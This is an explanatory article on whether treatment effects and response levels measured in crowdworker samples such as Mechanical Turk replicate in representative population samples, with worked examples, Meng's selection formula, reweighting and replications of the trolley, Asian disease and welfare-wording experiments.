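# Whether effects found in crowdworker samples replicate in representative population samples

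## Effects, levels and the two kinds of sample

Researchers who study opinion often run experiments by giving two groups slightly different questions and comparing the answers. Many recruit participants through websites where anyone can sign up to do small tasks for money, above all Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The people in such a crowdworker sample chose to join, and they do not mirror any country's population. Mullinix, Leeper and colleagues (2015), in *The Generalizability of Survey Experiments*, found that the workers they recruited were younger and more educated than a national sample, and noted that Mechanical Turk workers also tend to be much less religious than the public. For a population sample, a survey organisation instead draws people at random, with known chances of selection, from a defined population such as US adults. This costs far more, so researchers want to know whether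 what they find among crowdworkers would also hold for the public. That may depend on whether the finding is an average answer or a difference between two average answers.

### Two trolley dilemmas

Two dilemmas from moral philosophy illustrate the distinction. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and a bystander can divert it to another track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path, where his body will stop the trolley and he will die. Both dilemmas trade one life for five, but Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, point to two differences. In the footbridge dilemma, the death is the means of saving the five rather than a foreseen side effect, and the bystander has to use personal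 force, which diverting the trolley does not require.

In *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, a study of the Mechanical Turk participant pool, 74.0% of a standard sample of workers said yes to the diversion and 25.7% said yes to the push. Each percentage is a response level, which is the share of people who give a particular answer in one condition of a study, or their average answer if they rate something on a scale. A contrast, or treatment effect, is the difference in response level between two conditions to which people were randomly assigned. Here the contrast is 48.3 percentage points.

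The same study included workers with little experience of the platform. Other groups have produced their own figures for the same two stories. *Ok Google*, a paper on collecting data through voice assistants, gives the result of an older experiment by Hauser and colleagues. Awad and colleagues gathered their answers from volunteers who visited the Moral Machine, a popular website.

| Who answered | Approve in switch | Approve in footbridge | Gap in points |
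|---|---|---|---|
| Participants of Hauser and colleagues, as given in *Ok Google* | 89% | 11% | 78 |
| Inexperienced Mechanical Turk workers, *Tapped out or barely tapped?* | 83.3% | 21.9% | 61.4 |
| Standard Mechanical Turk sample, *Tapped out or barely tapped?* | 74.0% | 25.7% | 48.3 |
| Website visitors, average of 42 countries, Awad and colleagues | 81% | 51% | 30 |

The switch dilemma has the higher figure in every row, but the gap ranges from 30 to 78 points. That variation should not all be attributed to differences between the participants, because the studies also worded their questions differently. Chance contributes too, and could easily produce the 13-point difference between the two groups of Mechanical Turk workers (p = .16).

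The last row also has a different design. Awad and colleagues counted only visitors who had answered both dilemmas and a third, so visitors were not randomly assigned to a story. Their 30 points are a difference between scenarios, which is the gap between the average ratings of two items that may differ in many ways. This is not an experimental contrast in the sense used here.

### What random assignment does

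An experiment in *Switching Away from Utilitarianism* (Sheskin and Baumard, 2016) shows the logic more cleanly, because only one word differed between the two conditions. Sheskin and Baumard gave the switch dilemma to 100 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and randomly assigned each to judge either whether diverting the trolley was morally acceptable or whether it was morally required. In the first group, 70% said it was acceptable, and in the second, 36% said it was required, a difference of 34 percentage points.

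These workers were 60% male and on average 31.5 years old. Random assignment leaves the sample skewed but spreads the young men across both groups, along with differences in religion, mood, politics and every unmeasured trait. Apart from the wording, the groups differ only by chance. A statistical test shows that if the wording had no effect, a gap this large would turn up about once in a thousand such experiments.

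However, the draw took place after the workers had volunteered, so it could not include anyone who had never heard of Mechanical Turk. Repeating the study on the same platform does not solve this problem. When Sheskin and Baumard recruited new workers, the figures hardly changed (36% again for "required", 72% for "acceptable"). That is good evidence about how workers on the platform answered, but almost none about anyone else.

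(Random assignment has another limit, which matters for the trolley dilemmas in particular. It can establish that people answer the footbridge story differently from the switch story. It cannot establish which feature of the story is responsible, since the two stories differ both in the role of the victim's death and in the use of force.)

Each person in a study has two possible answers, the one they would give to the first version and the one they would give to the second. The difference between them is the effect of the change on that person. Nobody can observe it directly, because each person reads only one version, but the difference between the two groups' averages estimates the average effect over everyone in the study, called the sample average effect. The population average effect is what that average would be if the whole population took part. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018),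 in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, frame the problem as the step from the first to the second. Random assignment justifies an estimate of the sample average effect. Extending that estimate to the population requires some reason to think that the people who didn't take part would have reacted in much the same way, or at least that whatever makes some people react more strongly is unrelated to who joins.

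### Mechanical Turk

Amazon launched Mechanical Turk in late 2005 as a marketplace for small jobs that people did better than computers. More than 500,000 workers had at one time signed up, according to *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026). The jobs included labelling data for AI systems, moderating content and filling in surveys.

According to Amazon's *FAQs*, a person applied to be a worker by giving a name, email address and country of residence and accepting the terms. Amazon decided within three business days. Accepted workers saw a list of the tasks open to them, which Amazon called Human Intelligence Tasks (HITs), and chose which to accept. The client who had posted the task then had 30 days to approve and pay for the work or reject it. Clients could also reserve tasks for workers with certain qualifications, such as a strong record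 of approved work.

People in a Mechanical Turk study selected themselves twice, first by opening an account and then by picking the study from a list, and sometimes the researcher filtered them as well. The great majority of American adults never opened an account and so had no chance of being included. For the rest, the chance is unknown.

Crowdworkers did not join at random either. Kauffman began in 2015, when illness forced her to work from home, and came to rely on the platform as a full-time job. She writes that its marketing was aimed at single parents, carers, disabled people and others who needed flexible work. People who do this work for a living also become experienced study participants. Mullinix and colleagues cite a survey by Rand and co-workers, with data from 2011 to 2013, in which the median worker reported having taken part in 300 academic studies, 20 of them in the previous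 week. Such a worker may well have seen the trolley problem before, which is one reason to look separately at inexperienced workers.

Amazon set 30 September 2026 as the date for permanently closing Mechanical Turk. Purdue University (2026) told its researchers that they could move exempt studies to Prolific, another platform of paid participants, without a new submission if nothing else about the study changed. The rule is sensible administratively, but even if Mechanical Turk workers were found to resemble the public in some respect, it is a further assumption that people on Prolific do too.

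### The panel behind TESS

Much of what researchers know about how crowdworkers compare with the public comes from Time-Sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation. Since 2001, social scientists have been able to propose experiments to TESS, which runs the ones reviewers accept on a national sample for free. TESS accepted 11.2% of proposals in 2013 and 14.4% in 2014, by Mullinix and colleagues' count.

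For the experiments in their comparison, TESS used KnowledgePanel, a probability panel that the survey company GfK maintained. GfK picked telephone numbers or postal addresses at random, from lists that covered about 97% of the US population, and invited the people it reached; nobody could join without an invitation. It gave internet access to those who had none, so that the panel would include people who were offline, and it paid members for answering surveys. For each study it drew a sample from the panel. TESS has since moved to a similar panel, AmeriSpeak, according to *Time-Sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences* by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. NORC also selects households at random, from a postal address list to which its staff added missing homes that they found in person. It contacts the households by mail, by telephone and in person.

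When researchers know each household's chance of selection, they can correct for differences in those chances. If one household was half as likely as another to receive an invitation, its answers can count double. Researchers can't make this correction with a crowdworker sample because they don't know each worker's chance of selection. They can still reweight the workers to match the census on age, sex, race, education and region, but this doesn't ensure a match on other traits or on combinations of the listed ones. Mullinix and colleagues point out that a sample may have the right shares of older people and racial minorities but too few people who are both.

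A probability panel represents the country imperfectly because people can decline its random invitations, and more and more do. Mullinix and colleagues concede that falling response rates and the general reliance on standing panels make it harder to claim that any sample represents a population simply because of how it was drawn. "Population sample" therefore means a sample that began with random selection and has a documented method, and it is the best available benchmark.

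Representative population samples are expensive. A typical TESS study cost more than $15,000 for about 1,200 respondents, or a little under $13 each. When Mullinix and colleagues repeated 20 TESS experiments on Mechanical Turk, they paid about 40 cents per respondent per experiment, so a study of similar size cost about $500. Few researchers would pay thirty times as much for a representative sample unless the cheaper one was likely to give misleading results.

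### Does the contrast carry over, and does the level?

A crowdworker sample can give misleading results in two ways. The effect found among crowdworkers may differ from the effect in the population, and the level of their responses may differ too.

A sample can misestimate the level of an opinion and still give a good estimate of a treatment's effect on it. In late 2012 Mullinix and colleagues asked people whether a city should allow the Aryan Nation, a white supremacist group, to hold a rally. Some respondents first read a passage stressing free speech, and others read only a plain description of the event. On a scale from 0 (definitely not allow) to 1 (definitely allow), the free-speech passage moved the average from 0.44 to 0.59 in the TESS sample and from 0.52 to 0.68 among Mechanical Turk workers. The workers were more tolerant of the rally in both conditions, so using their answers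 to estimate American opinion would have overstated tolerance. Yet the passage raised tolerance by about 0.15 in the TESS sample and 0.17 among the workers, a difference well inside the margin of error. Most, but not all, of the effects in their larger set of experiments also agreed across the two samples.

"Carry over" can mean several things. The loosest standard is that the effect points the same way in both samples. A common standard also requires it to be statistically significant in both or in neither, but this depends heavily on how many people took part, since a small study can easily miss an effect that a large one detects. The strictest standard is that the two effects are the same size, allowing for sampling error. A researcher testing a psychological theory may need only the direction, while one who wants to know how far a message would move the public needs the size.

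The size of a contrast between conditions can also differ from one sample to another. Levels can limit it, because no argument can raise approval by more than five points where 95% of people already approve. Careless answering shrinks it. If 80% of attentive people approve in one condition and 30% in the other, but a fifth of the sample picks answers by coin toss, the observed shares are 74% and 34%, and the contrast drops from 50 points to 40. Careless answering may explain a result in *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality*, which compared Mechanical Turk workers whom the recruitment firm CloudResearch had approved, workers it had blocked, and an open sample. The gap between the switch and footbridge dilemmas was 62 points among the approved workers, 43 in the open sample and 21 among the blocked workers. The direction was the same in all three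 groups, but the size varied about threefold within a single platform.

Both questions also arise when researchers judge language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. To decide whether a model's moral judgments resemble human ones, researchers compare its answers with those of a human reference sample, often made up of crowdworkers. Some tests change one detail of a story and check whether the model's answers shift as people's do, which relies on the human contrast. Others measure absolute agreement, meaning how close the model's answers are to people's in value, which relies on the human level. Many report a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that is high when the items the model rates above its own average are also the ones people rate above theirs. Some researchers have a model stand in for a member of the public. The prompt in Pew Research Center's *Appendix A* (2026) gives the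 model a personal profile and tells it to answer a survey as that person would, allowing for the influence of question wording and order. In all these cases, the choice of people can change the score. A model that approved of pushing the man off the footbridge 26% of the time would match the standard Mechanical Turk sample almost exactly but fall 25 points below the average among Awad and colleagues' volunteers.

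## When a skewed sample still gives the right effect

Coppock (2018), in *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk*, uses a figure to explain how a sample can misestimate the average answer but still get the treatment effect right. The horizontal axis is an unmeasured trait related to both people's politics and their willingness to take part in survey experiments. Coppock plots the answers each person in the population would give with and without the treatment. The untreated answers fall as the trait rises. A shaded band marks a convenience sample, made up of people who are easy to recruit, such as crowdworkers. The band covers only part of the axis, so the average answer inside it differs from the population average.

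Coppock illustrates two cases. In the first, the treatment moves everyone by the same amount, so the average effect in a skewed sample equals the average effect in the population. In the second, people with more of the trait on which the sample is skewed react more strongly, so the two averages differ. The untreated answers are identical in both cases, so a researcher who learns only that Mechanical Turk workers are more liberal than the public can't tell which case applies. When effects vary with the trait, even a perfect national sample gives a misleading estimate of how crowdworkers react.

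### The selection formula

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives an exact formula for the error of a sample average. Give each person in the population a 1 if they are in the sample and a 0 if they are not. Then:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between whether a person is in the sample and their answer, f is the share of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers.

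The derivation is short. The difference between the two averages equals the covariance between being in the sample and the answer, divided by f. A covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, and a list of ones and zeros with a share f of ones has a standard deviation of √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f leaves √((1 − f) / f). None of these steps assumes random sampling, so the formula applies to crowdworkers as much as to a probability panel. (It does assume that the recorded answers are people's real ones.)

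The middle term is large for any ordinary survey. With 1,000 participants from a country of 250 million adults, it is about 500, so a correlation of only 0.0003 would put an approval rating off by about 7.5 percentage points if opinion were fairly evenly split. Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election, where the correlation between responding to a large online survey and intending to vote for Donald Trump was about −0.005. With a correlation of that size, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, are about as accurate as a simple random sample of 400.

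Meng's formula holds for any number that one can attach to each person, including the effect of a treatment on them. Putting the individual effect in place of the answer gives:

sample average effect − population average effect = ρ(effect) × √((1 − f) / f) × σ(effect)

Now ρ is the correlation between being in the sample and the size of the effect, and σ is the spread of the effects. If the treatment affects everyone equally, σ is zero, and so is the error, however skewed the sample. Meng notes more generally that the quality of a dataset depends on the quantity one wants to estimate.

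*Partial Identification of Treatment Effects for Generalizability* (2016), which deals with studies that only some schools join, lists four conditions under which the sample and population average effects are equal. If effects are constant, σ in the formula is zero. If the whole population takes part, f is 1 and the middle term is zero. If researchers sample at random, or if the variation in effects is unrelated to who takes part, ρ is zero on average.

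A crowdworker study can meet only two of these conditions: the treatment has the same effect on everyone, or its effect varies in ways unrelated to who takes part. Miratrix, Sekhon and colleagues (2017), in *Worth Weighting?*, call constant effects a large assumption. With yes-or-no answers, constant effects are nearly impossible. If a treatment lowers approval by 10 points, some people have switched from yes to no while others have kept their answer, so the effect differs from person to person. The researcher therefore needs people who switch to be as common among crowdworkers as among the public.

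That requirement is weaker but hard to check, because nobody can observe a treatment's effect on an individual. Even the correlation for plain answers can't be estimated from the sample alone, since everyone in the sample took part. Meng could calculate it for Trump voters only because the election later revealed the true vote. Experiments have no equivalent of an election result, so researchers must rely on indirect evidence, such as the subgroup comparisons that Coppock and colleagues made.

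The formula covers only the bias that comes from who is in the sample. *Designing Randomized Experiments to Predict Unit-Specific Treatment Effects* (2023) separates this from the bias that comes from who receives the treatment. Random assignment removes the second kind on average, but it can return if people drop out after assignment, for instance if a distressing version of a story makes some participants close the browser.

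### A worked example

Suppose half of a population is liberal and half conservative, but a crowdworker sample from it is 75% liberal. Without treatment, 60% of liberals and 30% of conservatives approve of some policy. Suppose also that each group in the sample is typical of that group in the population. The table shows the share who approve in the control condition and under two possible treatments.

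| Condition | Liberals | Conservatives | Population (half liberal) | Sample (75% liberal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 60% | 30% | 45% | 52.5% |
| Treatment that lowers approval by 10 points in both groups | 50% | 20% | 35% | 42.5% |
| Treatment that lowers it by 14 points among liberals and 6 among conservatives | 46% | 24% | 35% | 40.5% |

If the treatment affects all groups equally, the sample overstates approval by 7.5 points in both conditions. The errors cancel in the subtraction, and the sample gives the correct effect of 10 points. If the effects differ between groups, the sample overstates approval by 7.5 points in the control condition but by only 5.5 under treatment, so it understates the effect by 2 points.

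With two groups the arithmetic reduces to one multiplication. The sample has 25 percentage points too many liberals. Multiplying 25% by the gap between liberals and conservatives in the quantity of interest gives the error. The groups' control answers are 30 points apart, which gives 7.5, and their effects are 8 points apart, which gives 2. (Miratrix and colleagues state the general rule: the bias is the covariance between people's effects and their chances of selection, relative to the average chance. Here a liberal's chance is 1.5 times the average and a conservative's is half of it, and the covariance is again 2 points.)

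Treatment effects can be expected to carry over from a skewed sample better than average opinions do, mainly because groups tend to differ less in how they respond to a treatment than in what they think. Liberals and conservatives may easily be 30 points apart in their opinions. For their effects to be 30 points apart when the average effect is 10, the treatment would have to move one group 25 points in one direction and the other 5 points in the opposite direction, assuming the groups are the same size.

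In relative terms, though, the sample overstates the effect by a fifth (2 points on 10) and the level by a sixth (7.5 points on 45). A researcher who needs to know how large an effect is may therefore be no better off than a pollster estimating the level.

A skewed sample is much more likely to get the direction of an effect right than its size. It can get the direction wrong only if some people react in the opposite way to others. Suppose a treatment lowered approval by 6 points among liberals and raised it by 14 among conservatives. Approval would rise by 4 points in a population that is half liberal and half conservative, but fall by 1 point in a sample that is three-quarters liberal.

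Druckman and Kam (2009), in *Students as Experimental Participants*, studied the same problem by simulation. They were defending experiments on college students, but their argument doesn't depend on the participants being students. They created three hypothetical samples of 200 people and scored each person's political attitudes from 0 (least settled) to 1 (most settled). In the student sample, 90% of people were at 0 and the rest at 1. In a sample of party conventioneers the proportions were reversed, and a random sample clustered around 0.5. Druckman and Kam then simulated a persuasive message 1,000 times in each sample. When the true effect was 4 for everybody, the average estimate was 4 in all three samples. When the effect was 5 for people at 0 and shrank to nothing for people at 1, the average estimates were 4.5 for the students, 2.5 for the random sample and 0.5 for the conventioneers.

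Next they fitted a model in which the effect could depend on how settled a person's attitudes were. With this model, estimates from all three samples matched the true relationship on average, even though only 20 of the 200 students had settled attitudes. Druckman and Kam conclude that a skewed sample causes trouble only when researchers overlook a moderator or when the sample hardly varies on it. That follows for their simulation, which makes the strong assumptions that the researcher knows which trait matters and has measured it, and that the few students with settled attitudes react just as other people with settled attitudes do.

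### What reweighting can and cannot repair

Reweighting uses the same idea to estimate a population effect from a sample. In the worked example, liberals make up 75% of the sample and 50% of the population, so each liberal's answer should count as two thirds. Conservatives make up 25% of the sample, so each of their answers should count double. The weighted effect is half of 14 plus half of 6, which is the correct 10 points.

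The correction reduces precision because the estimate depends heavily on a few people. By a standard approximation, 1,000 participants with these weights give about as much precision as 750 without them. Miratrix and colleagues compared weighted and unweighted estimates in experiments run by the survey firm YouGov and found that weighting changed the results little but reduced statistical power. They suggest that researchers who only want to know whether an effect exists can often do without weights, while those who need its exact size should consider them. This advice applies to samples from high-quality survey firms. Miratrix and colleagues consider conclusions about the population rather tenuous when they come from samples like Mechanical Turk's, with or without weights.

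Huang (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results*, sets out two conditions for reweighting. First, every type of person must have some chance of being in the sample. If a platform has no members over 80, for example, reweighting can't make the sample represent them. Second, among people who share the measured traits, effects must have the same distribution in the sample as in the population. This condition fails when researchers leave out a moderator that is also related to participation.

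Suppose the size of the effect in the worked example depends on how carefully people read instead of on their politics. The treatment lowers approval by 14 points among careful readers and by 6 among everyone else. Half of the population reads carefully, but three quarters of the crowdworkers do, liberals and conservatives alike. A researcher who weights the sample by politics correctly estimates approval in the control group, at 45%, but still estimates an effect of 12 points instead of 10.

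Earlier exposure to an argument is a realistic moderator of this kind. Druckman and Kam describe an experiment by Druckman on a publicly owned casino, then under real political debate. Some respondents read about its economic benefits and a control group read nothing. Among attentive people, the two groups' opinions did not differ significantly, probably because these people had already heard the economic argument outside the experiment. A crowdworker sample that followed the news more closely than the public would understate the effect of such a message, and matching it to the census on age, sex and education might not fix this. Druckman and Kam therefore recommend comparing samples on the traits likely to matter for the particular experiment. Kam did this for an experiment on party cues and found that her students averaged 0.34 on a scale of political awareness, compared with 0.27 in a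 national survey.

Eagerness to answer surveys is even harder to deal with, because *Generalizing toward Nonrespondents* points out that probability samples also contain too many eager respondents, though fewer than convenience samples do. If eager people react differently from reluctant ones, an experiment could give similar but wrong results in both kinds of sample. Agreement between a crowdworker sample and a probability panel is therefore good evidence about people who join panels, but weaker evidence about people who never answer surveys.

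No test on the data can establish that researchers have found every moderator. Huang therefore proposes a sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong an omitted moderator would have to be to change the estimate by a given amount. Researchers can then judge whether a moderator that strong is plausible by comparing it with the ones they measured.

### How the scale changes the contrast

So far "the same effect" has meant the same number of percentage points. Statistical models of yes-or-no answers often use odds instead. The odds of approval are the share who approve divided by the share who don't, so 60% approval means odds of 1.5. In the most common model, logistic regression, a treatment multiplies the odds by a fixed number, which shifts the logarithm of the odds by a fixed amount. A treatment that halves the odds lowers the log-odds by 0.69 whatever the starting point, but the drop in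 percentage points varies widely.

| Approval without treatment | Approval after the odds are halved | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.5% | 4.5 |
| 60% | 42.9% | 17.1 |
| 30% | 17.6% | 12.4 |
| 5% | 2.6% | 2.4 |

The second and third rows show the liberals and conservatives from the worked example. The treatment cuts both groups' odds by the same proportion, but the average drop is 14.7 points in the population and 15.9 in the sample with too many liberals. Conversely, a drop of 10 points in both groups cuts the liberals' odds by a third and the conservatives' by 42%. An effect that is constant on one of these scales varies on the other, unless the groups start from the same level or the treatment does nothing.

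A sample whose baseline opinion differs from the population's still gives the right effect if the treatment adds or subtracts the same number of percentage points for everyone. If the treatment instead multiplies everyone's odds of approving by the same factor, the difference in baseline is enough to change the effect in percentage points. The distortion is modest when approval is between about 30% and 70% in every group, and becomes serious near 0% or 100%.

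Rating scales have a similar problem at their ends, known as floor and ceiling effects. Suppose an argument would raise everyone's support for a policy by one point on a scale from 1 to 7. People who would choose 7 without the argument can't go any higher, so their recorded effect is zero. If they make up 10% of the public and 40% of crowdworkers, the average recorded effect is 0.9 points among the public and 0.6 among crowdworkers, even though the argument is equally persuasive to both. Since Mechanical Turk workers lean liberal, this is most likely to happen with arguments for liberal policies that most of them already support. An argument against the same policy could still lower their ratings. Researchers can check for the problem before comparing effects by counting how many people in each control group chose the end of the scale towards which the treatment pushes.

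## Classic experiments repeated on crowdworker platforms

Researchers began checking whether effects carry over almost as soon as they began using Mechanical Turk. They repeated experiments with well-known results on workers and compared the answers with the published ones. Paolacci, Chandler and Ipeirotis (*Running experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, 2010) repeated three experiments on errors of judgment. Horton, Rand and Zeckhauser (*The online laboratory*, 2011) mostly repeated work from experimental economics, and Berinsky, Huber and Lenz (*Evaluating Online Labor Markets for Experimental Research*, 2012) repeated experiments that political scientists use. All three teams included the same problem about a deadly disease.

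### The Asian disease problem

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the Asian disease problem in 1981. Participants imagine that the United States is preparing for an unusual Asian disease that will probably kill 600 people, and they choose between two programmes. Half of them read that the first programme will save 200 people, while the second has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other half read that 400 people will die under the first programme, while the second gives a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will.

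Most people prefer the certain programme when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths. The two versions describe the same outcomes, since saving 200 out of 600 people means that 400 die, so anyone who cared only about outcomes would choose the same programme in both. The table shows the share who chose the certain programme.

| Who answered | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording | Contrast in points |
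|---|---|---|---|
| Students, Tversky and Kahneman | 72% | 22% | 50 |
| 450 workers, Berinsky and colleagues | 74% | 38% | 36 |
| 213 workers, Horton and colleagues | 69% | 41% | 28 |
| Workers, Paolacci and colleagues | 82.4% | 44.7% | 37.7 |
| Students, Paolacci and colleagues | 71.9% | 32.3% | 39.6 |
| Visitors to online discussion boards, Paolacci and colleagues | 76.3% | 37.0% | 39.3 |

The majority switches from one programme to the other in every row, so the direction of the effect carried over, but its size did not. The contrast among the workers Berinsky and colleagues recruited was 14 points smaller than among the original students in 1981, a little more than chance would easily produce. The workers matched the students almost exactly under the "saved" wording but differed from them by 16 points under the "die" wording. This reverses the usual expectation that the size of a contrast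 will carry over even when the levels do not.

The use of workers may not explain the shortfall, however. Paolacci and colleagues gave the problem to workers, students at a Midwestern university and visitors to discussion boards in the same two months of 2010, and the students also fell about 10 points short of the original contrast. When 36 research teams repeated the experiment for a project published in 2014, they estimated an effect between 53% and 67% of the original size, according to Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*. The 1981 figure was probably high, so a worker sample that reproduced it exactly would have been unusual.

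The comparison within the 2010 study is therefore more informative. The workers were more cautious than the students, choosing the certain programme 10 to 12 points more often under either wording, but the contrast between wordings differed by only 2 points across the two groups. Paolacci and colleagues report a standardised effect size of 0.39 in all three groups. Such close agreement is partly luck. The researchers dropped anyone who had seen the problem before or failed an attention check, and their test statistics imply that only about 70 workers remained. With so few, the study could easily have missed a true difference of 20 points between the workers' contrast and the students'.

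Changes to the problem can matter more than the choice of participants. In autumn 2020 Gaines rewrote it as a decision about loosening COVID-19 restrictions and put it to 1,000 members of YouGov's online panel. The panel's members were volunteers, but Gaines weighted their answers to represent the country. Under the "saved" wording, 57% chose the certain option, compared with 52% under the "die" wording, a difference that could well be due to chance. Most of the other repetitions from 2020 that Gaines collected found much larger effects, whether or not they mentioned COVID-19. Gaines's new wording may partly explain the smaller effect, because the phrase "200 of those 600 people", used for those saved, makes it easier to notice that the other 400 die.

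### Two comparisons with a population sample

None of the samples in the table for the disease experiment represents the public. Berinsky and colleagues came closer to comparing crowdworkers with the population in an experiment on question wording. Participants say whether the country spends too little, too much or about the right amount on either "welfare" or "assistance to the poor". The General Social Survey, which interviews a random sample of Americans face to face, has included this experiment since the 1980s, so a population result from the same year was available for comparison.

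In 2010, 24% of the survey's respondents said that the country spent too little on welfare, and 68% said that it spent too little on assistance to the poor. Among 329 crowdworkers, the figures were 17% and 55%, or 7 and 13 points lower. The gap between the two wordings was 38 points among the crowdworkers and 44 in the survey. Chance could easily explain this 6-point difference, but it is unlikely to explain the 13-point difference on assistance to the poor.

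The workers were less likely than the public to call for more of such spending, even though they described themselves as considerably more liberal and liberals generally favour it. A researcher who adjusted their answers to offset their liberal politics would have moved the estimate further from the public's level of support.

For a harder test, Berinsky and colleagues repeated an experiment by Kam and Simas, who had given a smallpox version of the disease problem to a probability sample in 2008. They had also measured how willing people were to take risks. Effects were estimated with a probit model, which converts a sum of influences into a probability. The coefficient for the "die" wording was 1.07 in the probability sample and 1.18 among 699 crowdworkers, a difference that chance could easily explain.

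For someone at the midpoint of the risk scale, these coefficients imply that the "die" wording cut support for the certain programme from 67% to 27% in the population sample and from 75% to 31% among the workers. These drops of about 40 and 44 points differ by about 4 points. Support itself differed between the samples by 4 points under the "die" wording and 8 under the other, so in this experiment the levels of support replicated almost as well as the effect of the wording.

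Kam and Simas found no sign that people's appetite for risk changed the effect of the wording, and there was none among the crowdworkers either. This agreement is weak evidence, because in both samples the margin of error on that result was about as large as the whole effect of the wording. Even a strong influence of risk appetite could have gone undetected.

### Other judgments and games

Paolacci and colleagues also repeated the physician problem, in which people read that an operation succeeded or failed and then rate the doctor's decision to operate on a scale from 1 to 7. The outcome should not affect the rating, because the doctor could not have known it. Workers gave 5.93 after a success and 5.13 after a failure, and students gave 5.63 and 4.86. The levels differed, with workers about 0.3 higher in both conditions, but the contrasts were nearly the same, at 0.80 for workers and 0.77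 for students. As with the disease problem, the samples were small and the comparison was with students.

The third experiment, the Linda problem, measures how often people make an error rather than a difference between conditions. People read a description of a woman and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but most people in all three groups chose it: 72% of workers, 78% of students and 64% of discussion-board visitors.

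Horton and colleagues also compared the level of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma online and in a laboratory. In this game, two players each choose whether to cooperate. Each earns more by refusing, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both refuse. Of 155 workers, 47% cooperated, compared with 37% of 30 people in a laboratory at Harvard who played for ten times as much money. Among the 74 workers who correctly answered five questions about the payoffs, 39% cooperated. Horton and colleagues call this close quantitative agreement, but the laboratory figure represents only 11 people and has a margin of error of about 17 points either way.

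Horton and colleagues' use of that result fits poorly with their own account of what online samples are good for. They distinguish research on levels, such as how many people support a candidate, from research on changes, such as whether anger makes people take more risks. They argue that only a representative sample can guarantee a credible answer about a level, but that an unrepresentative sample does much less damage to research on changes, where the main concern is usually the direction of the effect and its size is often secondary. This is an early and modest version of the idea that contrasts carry over better than levels, since it implies little about whether the size of an effect carries over.

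Another of their experiments shows how even the direction of an effect could depend on the sample. Before playing a prisoner's dilemma, 169 workers read either a Bible passage about charity or a text about fish. The Bible passage had no clear effect on average, but it increased cooperation among people who had had an experience that convinced them God exists, and if anything reduced it among the rest. If that is right, the average effect in any sample depends on the share of believers, and Mechanical Turk workers were much less religious than the public. The evidence is thin because the analysis divides 169 people into four groups, and earlier studies of religious reminders had given mixed results.

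### The Lucid replication and the "death panel" rumour

Coppock and McClellan (2019), in *Validating the demographic, political, psychological, and experimental results*, repeated the three experiments that Berinsky and colleagues had used and added two more. In 2016 they recruited about 3,500 volunteers through Lucid, an exchange that supplies researchers with respondents from many survey panels. The volunteers received cash, gift cards or points. Unlike Mechanical Turk, Lucid could fill quotas to match the sample to the census on traits such as age, sex and race.

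The welfare wording, the disease problem and the smallpox version all had effects in the expected direction. For the smallpox version, the coefficient was 0.90 on one paid platform (Coppock and McClellan 2018, online appendix), 1.07 in the population sample and 1.18 on Mechanical Turk, so the two paid platforms differed more from each other than either did from the population sample. In the fourth experiment, on free trade, support rose when people read that almost all economists favoured trade and fell when they read about job losses, as in the original.

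The result differed for the fifth experiment, which tested corrections to a false rumour that the Affordable Care Act, the US health reform of 2010, would set up "death panels" to decide whether old or seriously ill people received care. Berinsky had run the original in May 2010, soon after the reform became law. Some participants read only the rumour, and others also read one of three corrections. One correction cited only nonpartisan organisations, while the others also cited either a Republican or a Democratic politician. All three reduced belief in the rumour in 2010. On Lucid in 2016, their effects were smaller, with the possible exception of the Republican correction.

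Before any correction, the two samples believed the rumour to almost the same degree. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 meant "not sure", the average was −0.19 in 2010 and −0.17 on Lucid. In this case, similar levels of belief did not predict a similar effect.

Coppock and McClellan doubt that people on Lucid were unusually resistant to corrections, because the original participants had also come from an online convenience sample. They think it more plausible that opinions about the reform had hardened over six years of political argument. The matching averages don't rule this out. An average just below zero can come from many unsure people or from two convinced camps of similar size, and only the unsure people would be easy to persuade. The other four results also suggest that people on Lucid were reading what they were shown.

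Still, Coppock and McClellan reached this explanation after seeing the result, and they acknowledge that they can't be certain whether the times or the participants had changed. When they analyzed the parties separately, the only detectable difference between the two samples was in how Democrats reacted to the Democratic correction. Settling the question would have required testing the same corrections on Lucid and on another sample in the same year.

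### Old originals and strong effects

Most of these comparisons have the same difficulty. The workers who answered the disease problem in 2010 differed from Tversky and Kahneman's students in age, education and income, and they answered it 29 years later. Any of these differences could make the results diverge, or two could cancel out and make the results match.

The welfare experiment shows how much an effect can vary over time even when the sampling method stays the same. Across the years of the General Social Survey, the contrast between the two wordings ranged from 28 to 50 points, so a worker sample could have produced any contrast in that range and matched the survey in some year. The workers' 38-point contrast is a real test only when compared with the 2010 survey. This is the only comparison in the three early studies that used a population sample from the same year as the worker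 sample.

The choice of experiments also made success likely. Berinsky and colleagues acknowledge that the welfare and disease experiments have large effects. With 450 participants, a difference of about 9 percentage points in the disease problem would have been statistically significant, so by that standard the replication would have succeeded even if the effect had shrunk to less than a fifth of its original size.

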